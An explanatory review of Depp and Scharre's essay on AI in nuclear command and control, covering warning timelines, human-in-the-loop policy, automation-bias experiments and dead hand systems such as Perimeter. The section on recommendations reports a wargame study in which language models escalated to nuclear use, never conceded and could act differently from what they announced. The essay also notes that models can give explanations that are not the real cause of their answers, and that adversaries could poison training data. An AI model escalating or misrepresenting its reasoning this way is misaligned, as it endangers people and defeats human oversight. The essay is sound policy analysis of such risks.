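# Depp and Scharre's "Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability"

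## The essay and the nuclear systems it concerns

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, by Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, is an essay about the use of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks, an American website for commentary on defense and foreign policy, published it on January 16, 2024. Both authors then worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Depp was a research associate on its AI safety and stability project. Scharre was the center's executive vice president and director of studies, and had written *Four Battlegrounds*, a book about power in the age of AI.

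Depp and Scharre argue that AI could make nuclear war less likely by improving attack detection and by making it harder for an enemy to destroy a country's means of retaliation. They warn that the same technology, used badly, could have "world-ending effects". They think the outcome depends on how militaries divide work between people and machines. A rule that a human must stay "in the loop" requires a person to take part in a decision or action before it takes effect, but it does little to determine that division until a government specifies what the person has to do.

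The essay appeared two months after President Joe Biden met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in California on November 15, 2023. A few days before the meeting, Patrick, Magnier and Wang cited two unnamed sources in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* (*South China Morning Post*) who expected the two presidents to renounce AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge. Biden announced only that experts from both countries would discuss the risks and safety of AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023). Specialists told the outlet that a promise about nuclear command was the easiest thing for the two sides to agree on. Yet the State Department had just cut a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its international declaration on military AI, fearing that it would deter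 other countries from signing. Depp and Scharre still saw in the rumors "a tantalizing hint of the possibilities". A year after the California meeting, Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control over nuclear weapons, Semafor reported.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, traces automation in NC3 to the air-defense computers of the 1950s, which processed radar data, and to the satellites of the 1970s, whose software distinguished a missile's heat from the background.

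Land-based missiles fired from Russia would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) uses public documents and interviews with former officials to reconstruct what would happen in that time. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defense command in Colorado; to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. They consider intelligence reports and any existing crisis with the country concerned, as well as the sensor data.

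If the confidence is high enough, officers bring in increasingly senior people through a series of conference calls. In an apparent mass attack, they would probably skip the intermediate steps and connect the president within minutes of the launch. The president may therefore have to start deliberating before radar has confirmed anything. The five large early-warning radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, have a range of about 3,000 miles and could detect the missiles roughly ten minutes after launch. Radar confirmation matters because radar works on a different physical principle from infrared sensing, so a single fault is unlikely to cause false readings in both. Specialists call this safeguard dual phenomenology.

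Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and he or she does not need anyone else's consent. A military aide is always nearby with a briefcase that holds a menu of prepared strike options. Planners can also devise new options during a crisis, but they only have time to devise small ones.

Estimates of that time vary. Knight-Boyle reports that experts give the president less than ten minutes from the first notification. Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, allows two or three minutes at best for weighing the options, after subtracting the time needed to confirm the attack and launch American missiles. A commentary in War on the Rocks allots at least five minutes of the half hour to the launch sequence and 25 to detection, assessment, notification and decision together. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because the time officers spend confirming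 the warning reduces the time the president has to decide.

The remaining steps are the fastest. The president proves his identity with a code printed on a card. The command center turns his decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within one minute. Launch crews receive the message in seconds, compare its codes with those in their safes, and can fire land-based missiles as little as two minutes later. Submarines need about fifteen minutes. Five crews control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and the "votes" of two crews are enough to launch them, so the other three could refuse without preventing the launch. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

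The warning could also be shorter than thirty minutes. Hays estimates 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and a few minutes for an attack by submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles.

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, describes the two outcomes he fears most. A president might doubt the warning of a real attack and do nothing, or might answer a false warning with missiles that cannot be recalled. Having watched many exercises, he thinks a president would very likely be uncertain in the minutes after a warning. His remedy, which needs no AI, is for the president to order a response that begins a few hours later and cancel it if the warning turns out to be false.

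Depp and Scharre's hopes for AI concern the same minutes. Hays explains that software that combines the readings of many sensors could make a warning clearer, and so leave time for a longer conference with more people. He also says that an enemy who had corrupted the software's training data, or who could tamper with the data reaching it, might produce a false alarm that looked well supported.

The time pressure would ease if the United States could wait before responding. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, states that the country can launch its weapons during an attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces can survive a first strike. It adds that the most plausible scenarios would leave time for full deliberation. Outsiders cannot check how a president would act, and Hays notes that the United States deliberately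 keeps it unclear whether it would fire on warning, after the first explosions or only once the attack was over.

### Second strikes and stability

The option of waiting depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This capability largely produces strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who considered a nuclear balance stable only if neither side could destroy the other's means of retaliation by attacking first.

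AI might strengthen this balance by protecting communications. Submarines that survive an attack are of little use if orders cannot reach them, and many communication links run through satellites. Horowitz and colleagues describe long-endurance drone aircraft that could replace lost satellites and keep a radio network running. An enemy would then gain less by attacking the satellites.

AI might weaken the nuclear balance by making weapons easier to find. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive because an attacker cannot locate them and track them long enough to hit them. Machine learning could in principle do both by sifting data from many sensors. A government that expected to lose its missiles this way would have a reason to fire them early in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues are cautious, since a disarming strike would need accurate locations in real time. But they think states'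 belief in such a capability is more likely than the capability itself, and the belief alone could frighten a government into a more dangerous posture.

Depp and Scharre predict that governments that doubt their ability to retaliate will take the greatest risks with automation. A state with secure forces gains little from automating more of its warning or launch procedures, but an insecure one may accept a higher chance of accidents so that it can act faster. In their account, Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one, while American officials worry more about false alarms. If that is right, American progress in tracking other countries' missiles could push those countries toward the automation that Depp and Scharre want to prevent.

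### The recommendations

Depp and Scharre start from a sentence in the 2022 review, where the Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop", without exception, for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Hays records that General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, repeated the sentence to the Senate in March 2025, so the commitment was still in use after the change of administration.

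Depp and Scharre count the sentence, together with a British promise of the same year, as the first official policy on AI in nuclear command and control. They also find it incomplete. "Informing" could extend back to the warning teams and the software they use, and "executing" forward to the crews who turn the keys, and the sentence leaves open which of these actions are "critical". Their recommendations to the US government follow from that gap:

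- The Pentagon should issue detailed guidance on the human's role: which actions require a person, how much of the underlying data that person must review, and what safeguards an AI system needs against malfunction and deception.
- The United States should explicitly reject "dead hand" systems, which launch nuclear weapons, or pass on the authority to launch them, when an attack appears to have killed the country's leaders. Russia's Perimeter reportedly works this way.
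- It should adopt an official policy against placing nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed platforms, meaning drone aircraft or undersea vehicles that can go out on patrol and return, unlike a missile.
- Congress could write human control into law. Depp and Scharre offer this as a possibility, with the advantage that a later administration could not drop the requirement on its own.
- Washington should seek agreements with other nuclear powers, ideally with all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States, Britain and France had already issued a joint statement on human control in 2022.

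### The 2019 paper and the 2026 follow-up

Much of the essay's evidence already appears in a 2019 paper that Scharre wrote with Michael Horowitz and Alexander Velez-Green. That paper covers Perimeter, the danger of nuclear-armed drones, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should trust their own judgment. It also contains the cases Depp and Scharre use to illustrate that bias and related failures, including the Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

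Depp and Scharre's point about screen displays is modeled on one made by Horowitz and colleagues. In 1983 a Soviet warning system flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike" at the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, who rightly judged the alarm false. Horowitz and colleagues observe that the sensors had measured only a flash, and that displaying the word "flash" would have encouraged less blind trust. Depp and Scharre argue similarly that an AI system monitoring missile sites should report "fueling", which it can detect, and leave a human analyst to judge whether a missile is "preparing to launch".

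The two texts differ in purpose, and partly in the technology they cover. The 2019 text is mostly about older software that follows fixed if-then rules. It describes machine learning as too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and says cautious bureaucracies will probably adopt it late. It also tries to explain why some states automate more than others, pointing to a state's doubts about its second-strike capability. Depp and Scharre are advising one government, and they say little about those doubts. This weakens their last recommendation, because a Russian or Chinese government that distrusts its own ability to retaliate has a motive to refuse the limits they propose.

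Scharre and Depp (2026) returned to the subject in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a War on the Rocks interview held on June 24, 2026. They said that bringing AI into nuclear operations was one of many concerns at the Department of Defense and was "clearly taking a back seat". Work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3, but they said the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, and had used it for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They saw "modest progress" toward agreement among nuclear-armed states on human control.

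AI can enter nuclear decisions even when nuclear AI is a low priority. In 2024, Depp and Scharre presumed that AI would support intelligence analysis that a decision about nuclear use might draw on. They say the Pentagon has since pressed ahead with AI in fields including intelligence analysis. A system bought for ordinary intelligence work could therefore end up "informing" the president without anyone having treated it as part of the nuclear system.

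## Defining what the human in the loop must do

### Which actions are critical

Whether the American promise covers an intelligence system of that kind depends on which actions count as "critical". The word could be read narrowly, to cover only what happens immediately around the president, or broadly, to include the steps before and after the decision. Depp and Scharre illustrate the difference with an officer who hands the president an algorithm's recommendation to carry out a nuclear attack. A person has taken part, but may have added nothing. A stricter rule would require someone to first understand the data and reach their own judgment.

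The narrow reading is easier to obey and leaves the military free to automate almost everything else. It could lead to the system Lin (2025) imagines in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, where command and control runs without people from the satellites and radars to a high-confidence recommendation for the national leader. The leader still decides, so a human is technically in the loop, but the leader knows only what the AI system has supplied and cannot judge whether it is right.

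The broad reading would at least protect the work of the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command, but it is harder to say where that reading should stop. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a lieutenant general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2019, worries as much about the intelligence software, sensors and conventional command networks that feed the nuclear system from outside as about the system itself. He fears that small errors there could pass from one model to the next and grow, and that leaders might not know AI had shaped their picture of a crisis.

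A rule that put a person at every such point would cover much of the armed forces. As a more practical minimum, Shanahan suggests requiring officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) proposes that governments keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorize nuclear use, and require a person to carry information from one to the other. This barrier would stop an error from spreading automatically, and disclosure would let the person at the barrier know what to doubt, but neither measure would correct a distorted assessment that looked sound.

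Guidance would also have to define AI. Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. But at the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *PONI Live Debate* (2025), the space security specialist Sarah Mineiro said that American missile-warning systems already used AI to process sensor data. The two probably disagree because they define AI differently. Mineiro used a US legal definition that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. Much long-established warning software would meet that definition, so a rule based on it would apply equally to that software and to a new neural network.

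### Guarding against errors and deception

Dual phenomenology already offers some protection against a faulty warning. It helped in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles to Stanislav Petrov and the ground radars detected nothing. Petrov reported a malfunction. He had also reasoned that a real surprise attack would involve far more missiles, and he knew, as Scharre recounted at the CSIS debate, that the satellite system was new and might not work properly. Only the radar check was a technical safeguard, because his other two reasons came from knowledge that the warning system did not contain.

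Depp and Scharre ask whether AI needs a "dual algorithm", meaning two systems that use different algorithms and are trained on different data. A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows what this could achieve. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, each system detects 99% of attacks, and each raises one false alarm per 1,000 days.

Over a billion such days there would be 1,000 attacks. A single system would detect 990 of them and raise about a million false alarms, so about 0.1% of its alarms would be real. Two systems with unrelated errors would both detect about 980 of the attacks and would raise false alarms on the same day about 1,000 times. If both gave the alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 50%. If a tenth of each system's false alarms had a common cause and occurred in both, that would add 100,000 joint false alarms, and the chance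 would fall to about 1%.

| Alarm | How often a false one would occur | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One system | Every 3 years | 0.1% |
| Two systems with unrelated errors | Every 2,700 years | 50% |
| Two systems that share a tenth of their false alarms | Every 27 years | 1% |

Two systems are not independent if both read the same input, even if their code and training data differ. In November 1979 a training tape got into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Two AI systems that each combined all the sensor data would have agreed with each other about the tape. Lin argues that such a system would almost certainly have taken it for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report in one.

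The two systems' training data might also be similar. Nobody has records of a nuclear war, so developers would have to rely on simulations. The Arms Control Association warns that software trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks could learn warning signs that mean nothing in practice. Two teams working from the same military assumptions could teach their systems the same wrong signs. An enemy could do this deliberately by tampering with data that both systems use.

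Requiring two alarms also raises the share of attacks that the warning system misses, from 1% to about 2% in the example. A government that fears a missed attack more than a false alarm may not accept that.

The arithmetic also helps explain why Petrov's background knowledge was so valuable. If the daily chance of an attack were one in a thousand, as it might be in a grave crisis, one alarm from the same system would mean a 50% chance of a real attack instead of 0.1%. The sensors cannot supply that starting estimate, so someone has to judge it from the political situation.

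### What the operator sees

Depp and Scharre would have the software report only "fueling", even if "preparing to launch" might be correct and a commander with a few minutes left might prefer it. The plainer word might lead an analyst to look for more information.

Scharre made a similar distinction at the CSIS debate, where he opposed the motion that the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in NC3. Mineiro, who supported the motion, argued that software could classify missiles and calculate their flight paths faster, giving the president more of the roughly half-hour warning to think. She did not want AI to release weapons or devise the response. She also conceded that responsibility could not always be traced if AI had contributed to a mistaken picture of events.

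Scharre replied that a nuclear crisis would be unlike anything in the training data. A system could therefore perform well in peacetime, win its operators' trust, and fail when they needed it. Leaders who were unsure whether to believe an algorithm's prediction might end up more confused without gaining any time. In his closing remarks he nevertheless accepted using computer vision to identify a mobile missile launcher and report its position, but said that software that predicts a surprise attack would be "a terrible application".

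Scharre's opening speech, in which he called AI "completely unreliable", was harsher than the 2024 essay, where he and Depp expected better detection to strengthen deterrence. The format encouraged overstatement, and Mineiro admitted that she had probably exaggerated her own position a little. Scharre's closing distinction is a better guide to his view and is compatible with the essay. Lin's view is similar. He considers AI less risky where people can check its output against a clear fact, and poorly suited to judging intent.

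Depp and Scharre also ask whether operators may rely on the algorithm's conclusion or should have access to the raw data behind it. Access gives them a chance to notice a fault, but Mineiro spoke of petabytes of data, which no team could review during an attack. Operators also cannot rely on the software's explanation of its conclusion. Scharre pointed out that a language model can give a reason for its answer that is not the real cause, and Lin notes that people generally cannot interpret the numbers that determine how an advanced machine-learning system reaches a result.

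The human's role should probably depend on the task. Planners who choose targets in advance have time to examine the evidence, but a warning team does not. Its screens could show the infrared and radar readings separately, next to the AI system's combined assessment, so that the team could see when the readings conflict.

### Analyst or failsafe

The human in the loop could analyze the information, develop options and make recommendations, or could step in only when the machine fails. The second arrangement is faster and needs fewer people, but Depp and Scharre consider it unrealistic because people cannot watch a machine for hours and then suddenly recognize a fault and take control.

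Depp and Scharre cite the two Patriot shootdowns at the start of the Iraq war in 2003. Humans were in the loop both times, but because of a mixture of human and technical failures, the operators did not fully understand the highly automated system and were not effectively in control of it. Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the machine, and a rule that requires a human presence does not provide such reasons.

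A government that wants its officers to analyze still has to know whether they will keep using their own judgment when AI advises them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

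In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to answer the question, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These figures appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

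Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is correct. But the figure is weak evidence of distrust because they counted everyone who did not switch, which seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

The cadets' better results are encouraging, although the study cannot show that their training was the reason. The groups also differed in timing, since the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets paid attention to evidence of reliability, which is useful to know when writing guidance. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained.

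Nuclear warning differs from this task in ways that could make people more deferential. Participants could check the advice by looking at the aircraft, but a warning officer may have no comparable check. The advice was also often wrong, while a warning system might run for years without an obvious error. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems. The experiment could not measure what happens when a machine gives no alert and its operators miss a real attack. The effect of the stakes is hard to predict because fear might make an officer more careful or less able to think.

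A small experiment for an undergraduate thesis came closer to Petrov's situation. In it, 113 people went through five imaginary crises with North Korea and decided each time whether to strike first. In the last crisis, the warning data looked fairly harmless, but a system that participants believed was an AI gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike. Among people for whom the system had been reliable until then, 31% chose to strike, compared with 9% of those who had no AI advice and 9% of those who had seen the system make a serious mistake in an earlier crisis.

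About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and none received the same advice from a human, so they may simply have been deferring to an adviser with a good record. Even so, the result suggests that letting operators see their system fail during training would be an inexpensive precaution.

Training people only to distrust automated systems would also be dangerous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

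### When AI recommends a course of action

Advising a president on what to do raises a further problem, because the advice includes a view of how much risk to accept. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

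Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military use, in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Deadlines raised GPT-5.2's use of tactical nuclear weapons from 17% of its open-ended games to 100% of its games with a time limit.

Payne also simulated accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, an accident escalated a less extreme move by GPT-5.2.

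These results are poor evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use. The models played leaders, with no human to question or refuse what they proposed. The rules rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory and enough territory won the game. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. Newer models have replaced all three.

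The change under time pressure is still a warning for anyone testing such a system. A model that seems cautious in an unhurried trial may recommend something very different when an incoming missile leaves ten minutes to decide.

### Testing, review and the missing guidance

Several of these uncertainties are measurable. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy fellow proposes a standard assessment that defense and nuclear agencies would write together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would carry it out. They would measure how often a model invents information on data similar to that of its real task. They would also watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on the system and the people working with it. The results would help the Pentagon decide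 how much an operator needs to see and do.

Assessing one system at a time could miss errors that arise between systems. Fail-safe reviews instead examine a country's nuclear forces together with the systems connected to them. These regular, independent reviews look for anything that could lead to the use of a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for a new generation of them in every nuclear-armed country. Reviewers could no longer assume that systems behave as designed, or that tests can adequately validate them.

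Shanahan wants similar studies to include the conventional and intelligence systems around NC3, and wants governments to update the studies as AI advances. This comes closest to meeting the objection about distorted inputs, because the studies would cover the systems where the distortion begins. It cannot guarantee safety, since Shanahan says that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are necessary but insufficient.

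As of December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published guidance that answers Depp and Scharre's questions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Biden administration repeated the human-in-the-loop policy in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security. General Cotton restated the principle in Senate testimony in March 2025. At the CSIS debate in January 2025, Scharre said the next step was still to work out what the policy means in practice and turn that into internal guidance. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote that the necessary safety and security frameworks were not yet in place.

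Classified instructions may exist. They could help American operators, but they would not let the United States set a public example that other nuclear powers might follow, which was the essay's other purpose.

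## Ruling out dead hand systems and nuclear-armed drones

Depp and Scharre recommend that the United States promise never to build a dead hand system and never to put nuclear weapons on recoverable drones. These promises would let it set a public example without revealing how its command system works. Russia reportedly has a dead hand system in service and is testing a nuclear-armed undersea drone.

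### How Perimeter works

Soviet engineers developed Perimeter so that the country could retaliate even if an American attack killed its leaders. Depp and Scharre outline how it reportedly works. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who had talked to people familiar with the system, gave a similar account in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009):

1. In a crisis, someone in the defense ministry switches the system on.
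2. Sensors monitor the country for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If they register one, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders, and shuts down if it can reach them.
4. If it cannot, it bypasses the usual chain of command and gives a relatively junior officer in a bunker the authority to launch.

Communications rockets would then relay the launch order to the missiles. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system to reconstruct an exercise on November 13, 1984. A communications rocket took off from a test site, flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed a launch order to a long-range missile there, which flew toward the Kamchatka peninsula. In a war, such rockets would transmit for 30 minutes as they crossed the missile fields, and the missiles would launch without any action by their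 crews.

Former insiders disagree about how much the system leaves to people. Blair described a small team that carried out certain mechanical procedures while machines did everything else. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon, recorded two contradictory accounts. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would launch the rockets without anyone having to push a button. Nine months later, the engineer Viktor Surikov said that his team had designed this automatic trigger, but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized".

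The other interviews conflict. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that another general said the Soviets had stopped work on automatic launch because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the trigger was in place for use in a crisis. The junior officer in Depp and Scharre's account may therefore be the system's last safeguard, or may have little to do.

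The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty, and in 2018 senior Russian officials said it had been "improved". Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that Perimeter's capabilities are unknown and mentions an unconfirmed claim that AI software runs its central component. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin told officials that year to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems, however modern they already were. Descriptions of Perimeter from the 1980s may therefore be out of date.

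Perimeter's designers wanted to spare leaders from having to decide within minutes on incomplete information. A leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a warning is real. Thompson thinks the system therefore made the world safer overall. He adds that it was meant more to restrain Soviet leaders than to frighten Americans, which helps explain why Moscow kept it secret even from its own arms negotiators.

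Korobushin's interview gives some reason to doubt that Perimeter had this effect. He said that Soviet planners based all their calculations on launching while American missiles were still in flight, and that the command system could deliver the launch order to every site in 13 seconds. Soviet forces were thus preparing to fire on warning, which Perimeter should have made unnecessary. But the Russian defense ministry dates Perimeter's introduction to 1986, so he may mostly have been describing earlier years.

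The system is most dangerous when it is on. When asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin replied that it would operate only during a crisis. His answer is reassuring about peacetime, but not about a conventional war in which bombing has already cut the links to Moscow. One of the two conditions for transferring authority would then be met before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, and a sensor error could meet the other. RAND, an American research organization, treats a false indication of an attack from this system's sensors as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war, along with a false alarm from early warning and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

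### The proposal for an American version

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States may need an automated system because new weapons shorten the time a president has to respond. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Submarine-launched missiles take about 15 minutes, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and an enemy could use them to destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

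Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. AI would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin stress that this would be much more than a dead man's switch, because the system would assess the threat and choose the response. It could therefore act while the president was still alive and before any warhead had exploded.

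Depp and Scharre reply briefly that the United States should strengthen its second-strike forces instead of "gambling humanity's future on an algorithm". Lowther and McGiffin had considered that option and objected that it meant accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike, perhaps including the country's leaders, and the loss of part of the arsenal. It would also require radical changes, such as putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains, to a modernization plan expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

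The moral objection also applies to their own system. Automatic retaliation would not stop missiles already on their way, so if deterrence failed, the same Americans would die. A faster launch would mainly save American weapons that the enemy was about to destroy on the ground, and submarines at sea do not need it to survive.

The risk that nobody survives to give the order is harder to dismiss, and more submarines would not remove it. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), a reply to the proposal, suggests addressing it with mobile command posts, backup infrastructure, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Submarines could also carry a "letter of last resort", sealed orders for the captain to open if the government has been destroyed. The captain can then wait and look for more evidence. A stronger second-strike force would need measures like these to serve the same purpose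 as Perimeter.

O'Brien also disputes that the threat has changed much. Hypersonic glide vehicles are slower than ordinary missiles over long distances, so they give more warning, although their targets are harder to predict. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could surprise Washington, but the Soviet Union could have done the same with dozens of submarines. This is a good answer to the claim that automation has become necessary, but the old vulnerability to a surprise attack remains.

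O'Brien's case against trusting the software is stronger. Lowther and McGiffin mentioned the program that became the world's best Go player, but conceded that it learned by repetition, which is impossible with nuclear war. O'Brien adds that every piece on a Go board is visible. In a crisis, an enemy would feed false data to American sensors and attack the networks that carry their readings. People would struggle with that too, but nothing suggests that an automated system would do better.

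### Would current policy forbid it?

Depp and Scharre believe current Pentagon policy appears to prohibit a dead hand system. The policy clearly prohibits Lowther and McGiffin's design if nobody acts between the sensors and the launch order. It is less clear whether the policy prohibits an American copy of Perimeter with an officer at the end of the launch process.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review requires a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions. Perimeter is meant for a situation in which the leader is dead and cannot decide. A defender of such a system could argue that the president made the decision in advance by approving a standing order, and that the officer who carried it out was the human in the loop. But the officer might have only the machine's findings that a bomb had exploded and nobody was answering.

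A ban also has to allow for arrangements that the United States may already have. Blair wrote in 1993 that, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had the authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He presumed that they still had it. These arrangements resemble Perimeter in purpose, but people judge whether the conditions have been met.

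Depp and Scharre would reject any standing order to launch that "incorporates algorithmic components". Taken literally, this could cover a commander with delegated authority who relied on ordinary warning computers. A more precise rule would forbid machines from transferring launch authority or releasing launch codes based on their own findings. This would rule out Perimeter even with an officer in the bunker, but would still allow a general in a flying command post to conclude that Washington had been destroyed.

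### Automation as a threat

Depp and Scharre describe Perimeter as a safeguard against the loss of a country's leaders. A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to make a threat more believable. If an attack would bring devastating retaliation, an opponent may assume that no leader would order it. The prospect of retaliation would not affect a computer's decision unless someone had programmed it to.

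In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether this would work. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Putin decides whether to launch in one version, while in the other AI launches a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO ignored the threat, and said whether Britain should join in ignoring it.

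| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use with automation | Willingness to defy the threat with automation |
|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 UK adults, 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference: about 39% in both versions | Support for defiance about 9 points lower |

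The second study is probably the fairer test of public opinion. In the first, participants read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence because a real system might include an override. The effect on credibility remained, but the effect on willingness to back down became too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

Automation made the politicians more cautious, which is puzzling because it did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer. The politicians may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The study's design is another possible explanation. So few politicians were available that each read both versions, which may have drawn their attention to the difference.

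The public sample in the first study also rated the risk of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 points higher with automation. A government that wants to frighten its opponent could benefit from this perception.

These results do not show that Perimeter would be useful for coercion. The imaginary system responds to conventional military action and launches on early warning, without trying to contact the leadership or leaving the final decision to an officer. Perimeter is supposed to respond to nuclear explosions. Moscow also kept it secret, and a threat works only if the other side knows about it.

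The experiment also removed an obstacle that a real government would face, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that outsiders would find this extremely hard to verify, and that governments would have an incentive to bluff. Even a small chance that a government's claim was true might still influence an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz call the experiment's effects "meaningful but modest".

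The coercive motive for building a dead hand weakens Depp and Scharre's argument because their remedy, stronger second-strike forces, addresses the defensive motive. A state that can reliably retaliate has less need of a dead hand to protect itself, so Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend stronger second-strike forces. But they expect these forces to reduce only the temptation to automate "for defensive purposes". In their scenario, Russia already has a large arsenal and wants to keep the territory it has seized. Britain's own nuclear weapons did not stop its politicians from becoming more willing to yield.

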